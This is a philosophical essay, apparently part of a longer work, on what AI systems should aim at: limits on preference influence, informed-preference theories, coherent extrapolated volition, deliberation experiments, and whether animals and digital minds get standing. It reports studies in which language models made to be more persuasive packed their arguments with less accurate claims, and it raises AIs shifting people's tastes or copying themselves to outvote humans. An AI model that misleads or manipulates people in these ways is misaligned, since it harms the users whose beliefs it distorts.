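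Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between a person's average preferences with the AI and under the baseline. They limit both the distance at each step and the total over all steps. If we measure Dana's taste by how much she enjoys clips, it moves by 7 points and stays there for 25 evenings, a total of 175. A limit of 100 on the total would protect her. But a new liking for opera that moved her taste by 1 point would reach the same limit after 100 evenings, so the rule restricts small, lasting changes more than strong, brief ones. Because the measure uses averages, a system with an even chance of pushing someone to either political extreme might also leave her average position unchanged and count as having no influence.

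The baseline for measuring an AI's influence matters as much as the limits on that influence. Researchers can sometimes measure what people are like without a system. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections in which giving up Facebook made people less politically polarised and, by their own account, happier. For an educational AI, however, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline, since lessons are meant to change the student. They also admit that a no-AI baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence; an AI that left an addict's preferences unchanged would fully satisfy the limit on influence.

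The main objection to any such scheme is that someone has to decide that the running club is an improvement and the clips are not. They can't decide this from the preferences alone, because the old and new selves disagree. Kanwal and Tran accept this objection and say that the problem has no definite answer without further commitments about which changes count as improvements. They add that their framework at least makes those commitments explicit.

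A defender of preferences might reply that people also have preferences about how they change. Before showing Dana anything, the service could ask her what influence she would welcome. She might be happy to learn to like opera but not to learn to like shouting. Her answer would give designers a reason to protect her taste that doesn't depend on their own opinion of the clips. But that answer is another preference of the initial Dana, and an AI permanently bound by it could lock her into her original tastes. If the new Dana withdraws the restriction, the designers still have to decide which Dana's permission counts.

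Bob's case is easier, as long as he wants the truth both before and after his conversion. A rule against misleading him then serves both his earlier and later preferences, so nobody has to choose between them.

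## Can an AI aim at what people would want if they were better informed?

Dana's old and new tastes conflict over the clips, and neither is obviously the one to follow. Many philosophers would instead ask what Dana would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, which is her idealised preference. An AI that aimed at idealised preferences could give Anna the tea she meant to pick and keep the thirsty man away from the polluted river, and in both cases it could claim to be doing what the person wants. But no one is fully informed, so someone has to specify what a fully informed version of the person would be like, and the AI has to predict what that version would choose.

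### How the idea developed

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick described the basic version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A person's good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the results of every course he could take and fully imagined what each would be like. Foresight corrects ignorance, but it takes imagination to correct short-sightedness, since a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer and feel nothing about being in hospital thirty years from now. Sidgwick was not fully satisfied with this definition, because he thought that calling something a person's good also implies that it is rational to pursue it.

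Some desires persist even when a person sees the facts clearly. A man who went hungry as a child may look at a large bank balance and still be unable to buy himself a coat. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a stronger treatment called cognitive psychotherapy. The man would repeatedly call the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, such as when he is in the shop. Nobody would praise, shame or persuade him, so only the facts could change his mind. Brandt would count his reluctance to spend as rational only if it survived this process. The test can therefore rule out desires that early deprivation has exaggerated, as well as those that rest on false beliefs. However, it would approve a cruel desire that the facts did not weaken.

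The economist John Harsanyi needed preferences that a government could add together. His 1977 article *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* separated manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice. The last two conditions cover someone who has the facts but miscalculates or decides in a rage. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total on moral grounds, since information may not remove them.

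A fully informed person also needs different things from an ignorant one. A tourist in Japan would benefit from a phrasebook, but a fully informed version of her would already know Japanese and have no use for one. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) addresses this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. Likewise, the fully informed tourist would want her actual self to buy the phrasebook.

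### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from a case much like Anna's. Fred wants a diamond, which is in box B, but he guesses wrong and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. He then extends the idea from one man's mistake about a box to the question of what a superintelligent AI should do for the whole of humanity. (Whether humanity is the right group is a question about standing.) The AI would act on humanity's wishes under eight conditions:

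| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B |
| We thought faster | An extra week of thought would reveal a simpler plan, and the AI uses that plan. This also covers thinking better |
| We were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the AI does not count the wish to kill |
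| We had grown up farther together | The AI predicts how people would develop by dealing with each other, and not in isolation |
| The extrapolation converges | Where our future choices are unpredictable, the AI keeps the options open |
| Our wishes cohere | The AI acts where many people's wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object |
| Extrapolated as we wish | The AI includes only those desires that a person would want it to include |
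| Interpreted as we wish | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what we would want |

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find the result incomprehensible.

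Yudkowsky wanted these faults to count much more heavily against making something happen than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He gave no formula for any of this. Before finishing the essay, he also came to doubt that the initial design should include the rules about agreement, because requiring compromise could make a bad starting point hard to leave.

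Yudkowsky gave several reasons for building an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes. Any short list of moral principles leaves out most of what people care about, so an AI that followed the list might keep us safe but take away our liberty. Morality has also improved. Within living memory, Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and some practice that looks normal today may horrify people later. An AI built on today's principles would preserve that practice. If the programmers make a mistake, the extrapolation can reveal that people would regret it, and the AI can change course. If people would not want an AI to extrapolate their wishes, it should replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

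Yudkowsky did not recommend that ordinary helpers act on extrapolated preferences. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept the friend's decision, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. Wright's frightened patient would be safe from a doctor who followed this rule. Yudkowsky thinks that different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, partly because it could do so much harm by warning someone about a foolish request and then carrying it out.

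### Christiano's simulated reflection

A programmer cannot write down "what we would want if we knew more" without a precise definition, so the AI researcher Paul Christiano looked for one. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he proposed what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution.

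*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises a proposal that defines an AI's goal using a mathematical model of one person's brain. The simulated person lives in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and as much time as she needs. She can build pleasant surroundings, create colleagues and study ethics for centuries. The process eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximise.

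Nobody has to run the simulation. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog, defines the value of an action as

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection,

and has the AI choose the action whose expected U′ is highest. Suppose the AI is considering a plan and thinks it 70% likely that the person would judge it to be worth 10, and 30% likely that she would judge it to be worth −100. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the AI leaves the plan alone, although approval is the likelier verdict. The reflection also needn't be infinitely wise. If the AI cannot foresee some consequence of an action, then the person's opinion of that consequence can't affect what the AI does.

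Readers discussed several gaps with Christiano under the title *formalizing value extrapolation*. One pointed out that a person locked up to answer a moral question might grow resentful or ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would have the means to make herself comfortable, but he accepted that the process might change her values in other ways. For instance, she would realise that she was hypothetical when she found herself surrounded by infinitely powerful computers, and she might then decide that hypothetical people matter more than she used to think. Another reader doubted that an AI could use such an abstract definition to work out even that torture is probably bad.

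In 2021, Christiano and colleagues sketched a later version that stays closer to ordinary life. A person delegates to a slightly wiser successor she trusts, who delegates to another, and so on. Each step is small enough for the person taking it to judge, but many such steps can still lead to an outcome that the first person would have refused.

### Lives that must be lived to be understood

To compare two lives properly, a person may need to know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how one person could know this about every life she might lead. If she tries them one after another, her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones. Someone who has lived in New York cannot then find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know of little else, because not knowing the alternatives is part of that life. If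 she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, there is no reason to expect her to judge sanely after suddenly remembering so many lives.

Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A shy woman and a bold one notice different things about the same party. No person has every trait needed to appreciate every life. A being that had them all would be so unlike the shy woman that it is hard to see why its preferences should count as hers.

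The best reply is that few choices require this much. Anna only needs to know what is in the box. A patient choosing between two operations may learn enough from people who have had each one, without experiencing either herself. Informed preferences can therefore still be used for narrow questions with two or three options and a few missing facts. But the reply does little to defend CEV or Christiano's proposal, which require judging whole futures, including ones in which people live very differently from anyone alive now.

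### Information that changes the person

Brandt assumed that when facts alter a desire, they correct it. J. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can be represented in many ways, and different representations move people differently. A patient may read that 2% of people die during an operation, or watch a film of one of them dying. Both are accurate and vivid in their way, but she might agree to the operation after the first and refuse it after the second. Brandt's requirement that facts be represented in an "ideally vivid" way doesn't settle which she should see.

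In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb raises the related worry that taking in so much information could change a person's motives instead of revealing what is good for her. Someone made vividly aware of every death in the world today might stop wanting anything. True information would have caused her apathy, but we would learn little from it about whether she should take up the piano.

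Railton's adviser helps here. The overwhelmed woman has lost her appetite for music, but we are asking what she would want for the self who has not seen the deaths, and she may remember that the piano makes that self happy. Sobel points out that the adviser could also be unsympathetic. A person with vastly greater knowledge and powers might regard her ordinary self's life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. A designer could require the adviser to care about the person she advises. That seems sensible, but it relies on an opinion about which attitude an adviser ought to have, and facts alone can't settle that.

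### Two orders of reflection

The outcome can also depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose Ruth must decide whether to leave her house to her two sons or to a malaria charity. Her attitude lies on a scale from −10 (everything to her sons) to +10 (everything to the charity), and she starts at 0. She has two things to take in. One is a careful argument that the needs of distant strangers matter as much as the wishes of her family. The other is a month of conversations with people about what an inheritance meant to them. Whichever comes first moves her by 4 points, the argument towards the charity and the conversations towards her sons. Whichever comes second moves her by only 2, because she interprets it in the light of the view she has just formed. Then

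argument first: 0 + 4 − 2 = +2, so she favours the charity

conversations first: 0 − 4 + 2 = −2, so she favours her sons.

Both versions of Ruth have the same information, and either order is a reasonable way to decide. Further reflection does not make them agree. If each keeps alternating between the argument and the conversations, and each pass has half the effect of the one before, the first settles near +2.7 and the second near −2.7.

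The AI could treat the order effect as a mistake and give both influences their full 4 points, since Ruth would probably be embarrassed to learn that her will depended on what she did in March and what she did in April. That puts her back at 0, where she started. The better option, under CEV, is to classify the disagreement as spread and leave the question for Ruth to decide. This works if she has time. If she dies without a will, the law in many countries gives the house to her sons, so by waiting the AI may in effect decide in their favor.

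The order is one of many choices a designer would have to make. CEV extrapolates people together, because Yudkowsky expected social life to make them nicer and did not want to know what someone would become by deciding everything alone. Baum doubts that groups do better, because they are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and because individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy. The designer would also have to decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do about contradictions that survive it.

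We can't simply let the person choose the method. Ruth may have no opinion about how to reflect, or may have one that she would abandon if she understood it better. To ask which method she would choose after reflecting properly, we would already need to know what reflecting properly is. Her approval of the method afterwards isn't enough either, since both versions of Ruth would approve of their own methods, just as Bob would approve of his conversion.

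A defender of idealised preferences can accept all of this and still find a use for them. The AI could compare the results of many orders and methods of reflection, and safely rule out whatever almost all the resulting versions of a person reject. The versions of Ruth disagree about the will, but hardly any of them want the house to burn down or go to a confidence trickster. Yudkowsky hoped for broader agreement. He thought different starting procedures might all lead to much the same result, but he allowed that they might settle into different ones, each stable by its own standards.

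### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies appealing to the preferences people would have under better conditions. We trust someone with a good watch and good eyesight to tell the time over someone squinting at a distant clock, because there is a correct time and the first person is more likely to get it right. If some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, we have the same reason to trust informed and careful people about what is good. But idealising theories usually say that being preferred under the right conditions is what makes something good for a person. If so, there is no independent correct answer for her informed self to discover, and it is unclear why her informed preferences should outrank her actual ones.

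Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that people want things as they really are. When Anna reaches for box 1, she wants tea, not the coffee inside. Information connects her existing desire with the right object, so it has a purpose even if nothing is good independently of what people want.

This is a convincing defence of the first of CEV's conditions, and it also covers spotting a simpler plan for something a person already wants. The third condition, which favours the desires people wish they had, is harder to defend this way. Yudkowsky can answer that this condition also comes from people's own wishes, since Fred himself hopes to stop hating. But that hope is only one of Fred's wishes, and his desire to murder is also his own. If an AI made Friedman's obedient wife more the person she wished she were, it would begin by removing her disobedient desires. CEV protects her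 from this only if knowing more would first change who she wishes she were.

### Bad conclusions and unreliable beginnings

Careful reflection sometimes leads people to conclusions that most others find appalling. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence is bad if it harms them but not good if it benefits them. Benatar concludes that having children can be bad but never good, and that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he began to think about it, and infers that idealising a person's values made them worse in this case. Baum adds that nobody yet knows whether such cases are rare.

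CEV has a partial defence, because Yudkowsky's rules require more agreement for steering humanity into one very narrow future, such as by ending all births, than for keeping options open. The rules would block Benatar's conclusion unless most people's extrapolated wishes supported it. If they did, a defender of CEV might say that we should trust the conclusion, just as people two centuries ago should have trusted a prediction that their descendants would condemn slavery. But a moral discovery and a collective mistake can look alike from the outside. Anyone who says that Benatar's reflection made his values worse is also judging that reflection by some other standard.

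The objection can begin earlier, with the values people bring to reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare our values to a belief caused by a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may happen to be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. If so, an AI that extrapolates human values may only extend the errors already in them.

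Dale and Saad think versions of the argument that target all our values at once are arguably the least plausible. These versions also leave us no way to correct our values, since any principle we might use would be suspect too. Narrower versions target particular values. Some philosophers argue that evolution undermines our selfishness but not our concern for everyone's welfare, and others that it undermines our favouritism towards our own species. These versions leave room for information to correct our values. Someone who learned that she cares less about foreigners only because her ancestors competed with other tribes might stop trusting the feeling, as she would stop trusting the belief about baobabs. The debunking argument would then be part of the information her better-informed self considers.

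Another reply, from the philosopher Sharon Street, is to deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. If there are none, evolution could not have led us away from them. But this brings back Enoch's question, because idealised preferences can no longer be justified as a guide to an independent truth. Someone who believes in such a truth can answer Enoch, but has to explain why evolution would have led us towards it. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which they hope would let an AI act sensibly while such disputes remain open.

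### What happens when real people learn more

Researchers can estimate how a little more information would change people's preferences, though no experiment can produce a fully informed person. The easiest method is statistical. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels compared American voters who were alike in age, income, education and other respects but differed in how much they knew about politics. He then estimated how everyone would have voted in six presidential elections if they had known as much as the best-informed people like them. By his estimates, incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have with informed voters. An AI could make this kind of estimate for any survey question. But people who follow politics may differ from other people in ways that Bartels could not measure, so teaching other people the same facts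 might not make them vote the same way.

Deliberative polls teach people about the issues. James Fishkin, who devised them, invites a random sample of the public to answer a questionnaire. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. In *America in One Room*, held in Texas in 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues, and 844 others answered the questions without attending. Some opinions changed a lot. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from about 62% to 21%.

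A 2024 follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that participants still voted differently from the comparison group about a year after the event. Fishkin and colleagues attributed this to greater political engagement. The lasting difference in voting doesn't establish that participants kept the opinions on immigration or savings bonds that they held at the end of the event.

Participants read, listen, argue and meet strangers all in one weekend, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their minds. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, separated some of these influences by randomly varying the order of topics. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers questioned everyone between the two sessions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic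 with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion had more effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on views about the airport, which people had been arguing about for years. Information and discussion may therefore have the most effect where people have no settled preference, and where they help to form a preference as well as inform one.

People's conclusions can also depend on who they deliberate with. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in ten groups, each drawn from a single city. In private answers afterwards, the liberals had mostly become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and the members of each group had come to agree more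 with each other. An AI that took the agreement within each group as a sign of informed preference would have inferred opposite preferences from the two cities. Deliberative polls mix people with different opinions and provide moderators and balanced material, which probably explains why they so often bring the parties closer together. They also show, as Ruth's case does, that a designer's choices about how people reflect can affect what they conclude.

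### A machine that finds common ground

AI can now run part of such a discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
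2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. This is a modest standard, because the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. People often changed their views, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points.

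The machine does not check facts or brief the members of a group, though members do learn what the others think and why. If all five members believe that 16-year-olds already vote in most of Europe, it can write an excellent statement of their shared view, but that statement will include the mistake. The wording can also produce agreement by itself. A statement that young people "should have a meaningful say" may satisfy both someone who wants them to vote and someone who wants a youth council, but their agreement on it would not help an AI choose between the two policies.

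### Informing people one at a time

Other experiments work with people individually rather than in groups. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and very little among people who talked to the model about something else. The reduction was just as large two months later. For someone like Bob, who wants the truth, such a conversation comes close to what Sidgwick and Brandt had in mind.

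The same technique works when the information is bad. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42% of the persuasive effect remained. A person who has heard thirty confident claims about housing policy may feel better informed, and may keep her new opinion for weeks, even if many of the claims were false.

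Neither agreement nor persistence is enough to identify an informed preference. A group may agree because its members learned the same facts, because the quiet ones gave way, or because the statement was vague. Private answers help to detect people who agreed only to be polite, and factual quizzes show whether anyone learned anything. Repeating the discussion with different people and in a different order shows how much the result depends on how the discussion was set up. If a preference survives all of these checks, that is good evidence that information produced it. But a preference that fades may still have been the better informed one. For example, someone who forgets the budget figures after six months may drift back to the opinion she held before she learned them.

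An AI's predictions about informed preferences can be tested in the same way. Suppose a system predicts that tenants would accept a rent rise if they understood what the repairs cost. Before acting on that prediction, it could explain the costs to two hundred randomly chosen tenants and see whether they accept the rise. The test is possible only at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, so it can't check a prediction about what tenants would want after thinking about housing for a thousand years.

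## Is it enough that present people care about those who are not asked?

An AI can test its prediction about the tenants by asking them. But most of the people an AI affects never tell it anything, and animals and future people can't. Designers could give standing to everyone the AI affects (direct inclusion), or only to people alive now, trusting them to care about everyone else (indirect inclusion).

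### Living people who give no feedback

The contractors who trained InstructGPT in 2022 were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that training feedback has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and students in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers disclose little about their methods, so the clearest figures come from research. PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, drew on 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries, a more varied group than in most such studies. The average was 20 people per country, but many countries had fewer because PRISM includes census-representative samples from the UK and the US. All the participants spoke English and worked online. About 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025, according to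 the International Telecommunication Union.

These gaps matter because people want different things from AI. When PRISM's participants described how it should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, but fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Even people who care about each other can misjudge what the others want. In discussions of AI in education described by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, participants from several countries agreed that it should be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its answers should be good, whereas the Japanese and Germans meant that it should adapt to each student. A German rater who cared about Nigerian pupils could therefore ask for the wrong thing on their behalf.

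Baum thinks leaving out children may do little harm if their parents have standing, since parents invest so much in their children's success. But he notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. A gay 14-year-old whose parents disapprove of him can't count on them to speak for him.

Strangers may know even less about what someone needs. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities a system affects most are least able to get it corrected. People in a quiet suburb may sympathise with those the police stop and search, but they won't know how often the system is wrong.

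Designers can fix much of this by asking more people, in more languages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider it relatively straightforward to find representative samples. Indirect inclusion is harder to avoid for infants and animals, because they cannot answer questions.

### The case for relying on human concern

Russell's machines have no purpose except to realise human preferences, so even their own survival matters only as a means to that end. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that Isaac Asimov's fictional law requiring robots to protect themselves is unnecessary. People want a robot to survive because it is useful to them, so a robot that serves their preferences already has a reason to protect itself.

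Human preferences also include concern for others. In *Human Compatible*, Russell represents this with a caring factor, c:

Alice's utility = Alice's own well-being + c × Bob's well-being.

Suppose Alice's utility is her own well-being plus c times Bob's. If her well-being is 5, Bob's is 8 and c is 0.25, her utility is 7. For a sadist, c is negative, and Russell would let designers disregard such preferences. His slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), build on Harsanyi's work. If people share the same beliefs about the future, a policy that cannot be changed to benefit one person without harming another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Bob's well-being then affects that sum through Alice's utility, even if he has no standing himself.

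The same could be true of animals. According to Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell argues that human preferences already cover animals' well-being and that a machine would act on those preferences less short-sightedly than people do. Russell also finds it hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do.

Yudkowsky defends a similar position in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He would extrapolate the wishes of all living humans, and of no other mammals, for several reasons:

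- We could be wrong that other mammals matter, and including them would build in the mistake. If we are right, people's idealised wishes will protect them anyway.
- Idealised animals might want very strange things. In his example, they outvote humanity and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals and might fight over the AI. Counting every living person equally is a simple rule that they could all accept, and animals can neither sponsor the project nor object to it.

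Yudkowsky concedes that the worries about mistakes and strange wishes would, on their own, equally justify programmers in extrapolating only themselves, so his case depends mostly on preventing conflict. A reader commenting on the page questions whether equal weights would do that, since they would reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble.

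Keeping the peace also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky includes infants and tribes who have never heard of AI. He says that ignoring them would be unkind, that their relatives might take offence, and that they will live in the future the AI creates. But the last reason also applies to a young tortoise, which may live in that future longer than most of the people whose wishes shape it.

Indirect inclusion can still protect animals when only a minority cares about them. Suppose 100 people each have 20 points of influence to spend across all decisions. Five spend everything on stopping a cruel kind of farming, and the other 95 spend one point each on keeping it. The five win by 100 to 95, but they have no points left for any other decision, while each of their opponents has 19. Yudkowsky thinks this is fair, because programmers have no particular reason to favour people who care about animals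 over people who don't.

The minority would lose if the others cared a little more about keeping the farms. Yudkowsky considers a future in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, he suggests checking the result against the idealised wishes of the project's contributors. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. The artificial people would depend on the contributors' concern, so they are still included only indirectly.

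### Sentientist CEV

Moret proposes that an AI should aim for what all sentient beings would agree that they want, if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. He calls this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. By sentient he means able to have good or bad experiences, and he would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. His argument runs as follows:

1. Designers must decide whose wishes to extrapolate, because the AI cannot settle this for them.
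2. If they could extrapolate everyone, it would be wrong to extrapolate only men, or only the head of the laboratory. Those included might come to care about everyone else after reflection, but there is too great a risk that they wouldn't.
3. Animals and possible digital minds can also suffer, and leaving them out exposes them to the same risk.
4. Their risk is greater. People care less about animals than about other people, as factory farming shows. Digital minds may be cheap to copy, and wild animals go on reproducing and suffering without anyone's help.
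5. The possible suffering is so vast that even a small chance of it matters a great deal.
6. There are therefore very strong reasons to extrapolate all sentient beings, if it can be done successfully, though other reasons may outweigh them.

The comparison with men is the best part of the argument. Yudkowsky says that if people's idealised wishes wouldn't protect animals, then protecting them wasn't right. A designer who extrapolated only men's wishes could say the same about women. Yudkowsky might answer that this designer would be ignoring women's moral views, whereas animals have none. But newborn babies have none either, and he includes them in the extrapolation.

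One of the objections Moret considers is that predators might want the AI to help them hunt. He replies that their prey would count too, and that the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any creature has. The AI would therefore be unlikely to side with the predators, but it might side with the prey so firmly that it got rid of predators altogether, which many people would hate.

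Another objection is that including animals would be undemocratic because most people would vote against it. Moret answers that everyone a decision affects has a democratic claim to representation. He adds that a vote held long ago might have left out many powerless humans. He also answers the complaint that extrapolating only humans is simpler, replying that extrapolating one person is simpler still.

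Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, objects that extrapolation would replace humanity with an improved version of itself. Moret replies that the AI would improve only its models of people's minds and leave the people as they are.

The most serious problem is that including more kinds of being makes the result less predictable. Moret admits that nobody knows what an idealised squirrel would want. He thinks leaving animals out is more dangerous, but his argument that they want to avoid suffering doesn't require knowing their other wishes. Designers could therefore let animals' interests block an action that would cause them severe suffering, without giving idealised animals a say in other matters, such as how cities should look. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that predicted wishes should count more towards stopping things than towards making them happen.

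It is also unclear how much each being should count. A reader commenting on *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* on the LessWrong forum asked whether an ant would count equally. Baum raises a similar problem about AIs, which could outvote everyone else by copying themselves. He adds that refusing them a vote for that reason would resemble apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

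In Moret's partial answer, the AI would at each moment follow only the wishes of beings who already exist, so it couldn't make its task easier by creating millions of minds that are easy to please. Because new minds would gain standing once they existed, those who already have it might still create allies. New minds could also suffer before their wishes counted, although Moret expects the AI to step in once they exist.

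Moret is unsure whether anyone should attempt his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but failed to recognise their suffering might create enormous numbers of them in misery. People who want a human-only system might also react so strongly against the attempt that animals ended up worse off.

### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose ten people each gain 1 from a policy that costs animals 100 in total. Each person cares a little about animals and gives that cost a weight of 0.005, so it reduces her utility by 0.5. The result depends on who has standing and on whether the AI counts people's concern for animals:

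| Who has standing | Does people's concern count? | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Yes | 10 − 5 = 5 | Approve |
| People and animals | No | 10 − 100 = −90 | Refuse |
| People and animals | Yes | 10 − 5 − 100 = −95 | Refuse |
| People only | No | 10 | Approve |

If people and animals both have standing and people's concern also counts, the AI counts the harm 1.05 times, once for the animals and 0.05 through the people. The extra 0.05 doesn't change the decision here, but it would if the harm to the animals were 9.8. The AI would approve the policy if it counted that harm once, since 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, but refuse it if it counted the harm 1.05 times, since 10 − 10.29 = −0.29.

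The error grows with the number of people who care. If 990 onlookers, who gain nothing, give the harm the same weight as the original ten do, human concern alone counts it five times, and including the animals as well makes it six. So indirect inclusion can give an animal too much weight as well as too little. It can count a panda's pain many times while leaving out the same pain in a fish that nobody has heard of. The same problem arose when the film star's fans won him the drug.

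The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this kind of double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's preferences about what they themselves get from their preferences about what others get, and argued that utilitarians should count only the first kind. In the example, each person would then count for the 1 she gains, and the animals for the 100 they lose.

Excluding people's concern for the animals works only if the animals themselves have standing. Otherwise, it removes their only protection, and the policy scores 10. An AI should therefore ignore people's concern for another being only when the AI already counts that being directly.

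Some of that concern may also be a loss to the person who feels it. If each of the ten would lose 0.1 through her own distress at the animals' suffering, the AI should count that loss, making the total 10 − 1 − 100 = −91. But her distress is hard to separate from her wish that the animals not suffer, because both would lead her to oppose the policy.

### Would reflection make people care more?

Defenders of indirect inclusion can accept that people care too little about animals now and still expect reflection to change this. The ten people would reject the policy only if each gave the animals' loss a weight above 0.01, twice the present figure. For the loss to count as much as it does under direct inclusion, each would have to give it a weight of 0.1, twenty times the present figure.

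Some evidence suggests that people can change this way. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus restaurants, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

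The short class had a real effect, but the students had read an article defending vegetarianism, so persuasion may explain the effect more than reflection does. Over half of them still didn't condemn factory farming. More reflection could also strengthen values that are bad for animals. In the online discussion *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, a contributor asks how anyone could be sure that no idealised human would want to preserve nature as it is, or to live a pastoral life among unmodified animals. A person could want either after careful thought, and if they got it, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten.

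### Who lets the others in?

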